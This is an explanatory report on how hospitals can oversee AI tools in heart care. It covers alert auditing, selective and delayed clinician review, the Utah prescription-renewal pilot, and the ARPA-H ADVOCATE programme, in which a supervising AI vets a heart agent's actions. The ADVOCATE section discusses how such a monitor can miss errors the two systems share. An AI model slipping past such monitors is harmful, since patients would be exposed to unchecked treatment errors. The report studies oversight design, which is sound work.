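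The protocol would expose one kind of silent fault within days. If someone switches off the link between the software and the nurse's list, the next weekly count will show alerts that were produced but not received. This works only if the hospital can see both counts. In the Philips case, the recordings disappeared inside the company's monitoring centre, so customers could not have counted them. A hospital that buys a monitoring service should require the supplier to provide these counts and let an outsider audit them.

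A second kind of fault would leave the weekly count looking normal. Suppose the hospital buys new ECG machines whose signal differs slightly, and the software misses many more weak hearts. Every ECG still receives a result and every alert still reaches the nurse, but there are fewer alerts. A fall from 31 a week to 15 would be obvious, since chance would produce a week that low less than once in 500 weeks. A fall from 31 to 25 might take a month or more to stand out. The protocol would eventually detect the problem, but some patients would already have been falsely reassured.

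### Evidence and judgement in the protocol

The rule that no one should treat a patient based on an alert alone has the strongest evidence, because Anumana's validation study measured how often a flag is wrong. The case for local testing is also fairly strong, because the aortic stenosis software described earlier was much less sensitive in one study than in another. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a published figure will hold for its own patients. However, no trial has compared patients' health in hospitals that test locally and hospitals that do not.

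Indirect evidence supports having a nurse review alerts first. Clinicians in EAGLE lost interest after receiving alerts about patients with known heart disease, and clinics that monitor implanted heart devices save staff time when someone filters the alerts first. Neither finding shows that a nurse would filter AI-ECG alerts safely.

The case for a weekly count is based on the Philips and iRhythm failures, in which recordings disappeared before anyone reviewed them. No one has measured how many such faults a weekly count would catch, but counting takes little effort and the reasoning is simple.

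Recording why clinicians override the tool would help a hospital separate sensible refusals from careless ones. It may also irritate clinicians, as the repeated reminders did in EAGLE, and there is no good evidence that it improves their decisions.

The deadlines, the deputies, the 10% limit on overdue alerts and the choice of who can stop the tool are all judgements. Two working days for a first review seems reasonable for a patient who is stable at home, but no study has compared it with one day or five. A hospital should therefore treat its first version of the protocol as a trial, record how often each rule applies, and change the limits that prove too strict or too loose.

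## Can human review be safely reduced?

Some hospital leaders no longer think clinicians can check everything AI produces. At a conference in April 2026, Michael Pfeffer, the chief information officer of Stanford Health Care, said that a human in the loop was neither feasible nor necessary in every case, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*. Sri Adusumalli, a cardiologist and senior information officer at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia, said that hospitals rely on human review for safety even though people are "terrible at vigilance of algorithms" and there are too few of them to do the reviewing.

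Hospitals are also short of people to act on the results. Adusumalli pointed out that a patient flagged by ECG or CT software may wait for an echocardiogram and then for an appointment. Removing the reviewer would not shorten either wait, and could lengthen both if the reviewer had been filtering out false alarms. Pfeffer said that before introducing a tool, Stanford works out how many more cardiologists it would need.

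The case for reducing human review is strongest for long heart recordings, because software missed far fewer serious rhythms than technicians did in one large study. There is much less evidence for letting AI change a patient's treatment unsupervised.

### Reasons to keep a clinician involved

A tool can work well for hundreds of patients and still have a dangerous flaw. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had Google's AMIE interview 100 patients by text before urgent appointments at a Boston primary care clinic. A doctor watched every conversation live and never had to stop one for safety reasons. But with a sample of 100, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could plausibly be as high as 3%. Live supervision also takes up a doctor's time for the whole conversation, so it suits a trial better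 than a busy clinic.

Clinicians may also have information that the software lacks. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that patients renewing a prescription sometimes mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then has to judge whether the drug caused it. In the Boston study, independent doctors rated AMIE's treatment plans about as safe and appropriate as those of the clinicians who saw the patients, but less practical and less cost-effective.

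Patients' expectations also matter, though they may change with experience. Patients in the Boston study viewed AI more favourably after talking to AMIE. But they had volunteered and were due to see a clinician within five days, so their answers do not show that they would accept care from AI alone.

A clinician does not necessarily need to check every output. A reviewer who rejects too many correct answers can make the final answers less accurate than the software's own, as the earlier calculation showed.

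### Software and technicians reading the same recordings

Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, tested whether software could replace the technicians who read recordings from ambulatory heart monitors. They used recordings from 14,606 US patients, who wore a monitor for an average of two weeks between 2016 and 2019. Originally, 167 technicians had read the recordings with the help of an older algorithm. The researchers then ran the same recordings through newer software called DeepRhythmAI.

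Panels made up mostly of cardiologists judged a sample of 5,235 short strips without knowing what the software or the technicians had reported. The critical arrhythmias included atrial fibrillation lasting at least 30 seconds, ventricular tachycardia lasting at least ten seconds, long pauses and complete heart block. A diagnosis counted as missed only if no episode of that rhythm in the recording was reported.

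| | DeepRhythmAI | Technicians |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity for critical arrhythmias | 98.6% | 80.3% |
| Missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients | 3.2 | 44.3 |
| False alarms per 1,000 days of recording | 12 | 5 |
| Recordings per false alarm | 6 | 14 |
| Sensitivity for ventricular tachycardia | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Share of ventricular tachycardia alarms that were correct | 27.2% | 67.7% |

For every 1,000 patients, the software would prevent about 41 missed diagnoses and add about 95 false alarms. That seems a good trade-off, because a physician can check an abnormal rhythm on the tracing. The alarms for ventricular tachycardia are more concerning, because nearly three in four were false, and an alarm for such a dangerous rhythm may require someone to phone the patient at once.

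Compared with the software, the technicians did worst on long recordings. They missed about eight times as many diagnoses as the software in recordings of one or two days, and about 18 times as many in those of eight days or more. Johnson and colleagues suggest that time pressure and the amount of data contributed. The older algorithm the technicians used probably contributed too, so they might have missed fewer diagnoses with better software.

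Johnson and colleagues consider it safe to use the software without technicians. A physician would still confirm the episodes it selected, but nobody would look at the rest of the recording. If the 70-year-old woman wore a monitor for two weeks and the software found nothing wrong, no human would see any of the about 1.4 million heartbeats the monitor recorded.

The study used old recordings, so no doctor received the software's alarms. It is therefore unclear how quickly doctors would respond, whether they would start ignoring the alarms, or whether patients would be better off. An arrhythmia that both the software and the technicians missed would not appear in the figures. The results also come from only one type of monitor. Comparing stored recordings cannot reveal a delivery fault like the one at Philips.

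The study also did not test technicians working with DeepRhythmAI. In *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, a trial of screening for atrial fibrillation, iRhythm's deep-learning algorithm picks out possible arrhythmias, and technicians review them before they are reported. A similar arrangement might remove many of DeepRhythmAI's false alarms, but technicians could also reject some real arrhythmias.

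Medicalgorithmics, which makes DeepRhythmAI, provided the technology and statistical analysis for the study and paid consulting fees to its lead author. None of the company's employees sat on the steering committee. A trial in which doctors act on the results would be a sensible next step before clinics stop using technicians.

### Four ways to organise review

Hospitals can choose one of several arrangements or combine them. The last column of this table shows who is best placed to prevent harm. A court might hold someone else responsible, especially as makers of autonomous software do not always accept liability for it.

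| Design | Work saved | Errors it can miss | Who remains responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinician reviews every output | Some of the original task, but none of the checking | Errors the reviewer accepts, and cases that never reach the reviewer | The clinician who approves the output |
| A clinician reviews uncertain or high-risk outputs | Checking of routine cases | Confident mistakes that the software treats as routine | The clinician for reviewed cases, and the hospital for the rule that selects them |
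| A clinician audits a random sample | Nearly all the checking | Most individual errors, and rare faults | The hospital, which sets the sample size and acts on the findings |
| A second AI checks the first and refers some cases to a clinician | Checking of every case that is not referred | Mistakes that both systems make | The hospital for using the two systems, and the clinician for referred cases |

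### Reviewing every output later

A clinician can review every output later, rather than while the patient waits. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested delayed review with a version of AMIE called g-AMIE. g-AMIE interviewed actors playing patients in 60 invented cases, which were not specific to heart care. It was designed not to give individual medical advice. It drafted a medical note and a message to the patient, and a primary care doctor later edited both and decided whether to send the message.

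This review still took doctors about 60% as long as a full consultation by text. The comparison is approximate because the consultation times came from an earlier study. Doctors also found the review mentally demanding, partly because g-AMIE wrote long notes.

The doctors' edits did not reliably improve g-AMIE's drafts. Independent doctors judged that the edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in only four of the 60 cases and reduced it in 13. When human clinicians had done the interviews under the same rules, editing tended to help. The reviewing doctors may have had less to add to g-AMIE's drafts, which were better to begin with. They did consistently correct details that g-AMIE had made up.

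The reviewers had no specific training for this job, and practice might improve their results. All the researchers worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet. A cardiology clinic would need its own test, with real patients and access to their scans and records.

### Reviewing selected cases

Utah has published some of the clearest figures on selective review, although they are not specific to heart care. In a pilot there, an AI system from Doctronic handles prescription renewal requests. The state waived legal requirements that would have prevented the pilot, and the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

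Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the AI can renew drugs in that class by itself, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. It continues to send uncertain cases to a doctor. Results from the first five months, when doctors were still reviewing the AI's recommendations, appear in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. For every 1,000 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

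- The AI recommended 720 renewals. Doctors agreed with 655 and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 65.
- The AI referred 280 requests to a doctor. Doctors thought 193 of these referrals were appropriate and 87 were too cautious.

If doctors had seen only the referred requests, they would have had 72% fewer to review, but 65 patients would have received a renewal that a doctor would have wanted to look into further. Many of those renewals were probably harmless, but with some heart failure drugs, a dangerous rise in potassium could go unnoticed without a blood test.

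Even if doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, or 120 in every 10,000 renewals. In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that a renewal involves reassessing the dose and checking for side effects. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the AI, but TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford finds the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries.

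A hospital should not use the software's uncertainty alone to choose which cases a clinician reviews, because software can report high confidence in a wrong reading of an echo with a poor view. The hospital could also send a clinician every result that might change treatment, such as an ejection fraction close to 35%, even when the software reports high confidence.

### Auditing a random sample

Auditing a random sample saves the most work but does little to protect individual patients. Suppose a clinic uses DeepRhythmAI on 10,000 recordings a year and a technician rereads one in 20. At the rate in the study, the software would miss 32 diagnoses. The 500 audited recordings would contain one or two of these on average, and in about one year in five they would contain none. The technician might also overlook an arrhythmia that the software missed.

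An audit is better at detecting a large drop in the software's accuracy. Suppose a faulty update raised the software's missed diagnoses from 3.2 to 44.3 per 1,000 patients, the technicians' rate. A month's audit would then have about an 85% chance of finding at least one missed diagnosis, assuming the technician spots every error in the sample.

Audit works well alongside selective review. A clinician can check the high-risk cases before anyone acts on them, while auditing a random sample of the rest shows whether the software is wrongly classifying some as routine.

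### Using a second AI as supervisor

The US government is funding an attempt to replace much of the routine human checking of AI in heart care with checking by a second AI. In September 2026, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) announced six teams for its $62.7 million ADVOCATE programme. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc are each developing an AI agent to support people with heart failure between appointments. Stanford University is building the AI that will supervise these agents, and Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will test the technology in health systems.

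ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) describes a heart agent that could start or change some prescriptions, and a supervisor that would assess the risk and accuracy of each proposed action before letting it proceed or sending it to a clinician. The supervisor could also switch the agent to a safe mode if the agent's reasoning deteriorated. The stated aim is to move beyond having clinicians approve every output before treatment, but health systems must still require approval in high-risk situations.

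Before the large patient trials, the heart agent must have a serious error rate below 3%, and the supervisor must judge the agent's accuracy correctly more than 95% of the time. As a rough illustration, suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions, 30 of them serious errors, and the supervisor correctly classifies 95% of both the errors and the sound proposals. The supervisor would stop 28 or 29 errors and miss one or two. It would also refer about 49 sound proposals to clinicians, who would review about 77 cases in total instead of 1,000.

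That calculation assumes the supervisor is no more likely to fail on the agent's mistakes than on other cases. If both systems relied on the same outdated medication list, they could easily make the same mistake. If the supervisor missed half the serious errors for reasons like this, 15 would reach patients. ARPA-H wants the teams to train the two systems independently, which should reduce weaknesses the models share but would not correct errors in a patient's record.

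Rahul Deo (2026), a co-founder of Atman Health, warns that one wrong adjustment to heart failure treatment can cause high potassium, kidney injury or an abnormal heart rhythm. Atman uses a language model to talk to patients and read records, but leaves treatment decisions to a separate program with more than 9,000 explicit clinical criteria. A cardiologist could see which criteria led to a recommendation, making it easier to check than a language model's answer.

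### Heart devices that already act alone

Some heart devices already act without a clinician approving each action. An implanted defibrillator delivers its shock within seconds, because the patient could die waiting for a doctor. Conventional defibrillators follow rules and settings that a clinician has programmed, and the clinic can review the stored recordings afterwards. Smartwatch pulse alerts also reach the owner without a clinician checking them, but a doctor still has to confirm the diagnosis and prescribe treatment.

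ADVOCATE's agents would have a much broader job, which includes adjusting drugs over months. ARPA-H describes its goal as the first FDA-authorised AI agent of this kind, so patients cannot yet get an authorised one. The teams have 24 months from the award of their contracts, until about September 2028, to apply for authorisation. ARPA-H acknowledges on its *ADVOCATE* page that there is no clear way yet to ensure that such agents work safely and effectively at scale. The programme's final phase will randomly assign patients to an agent or to usual care, and compare hospital admissions, deaths and serious adverse events.
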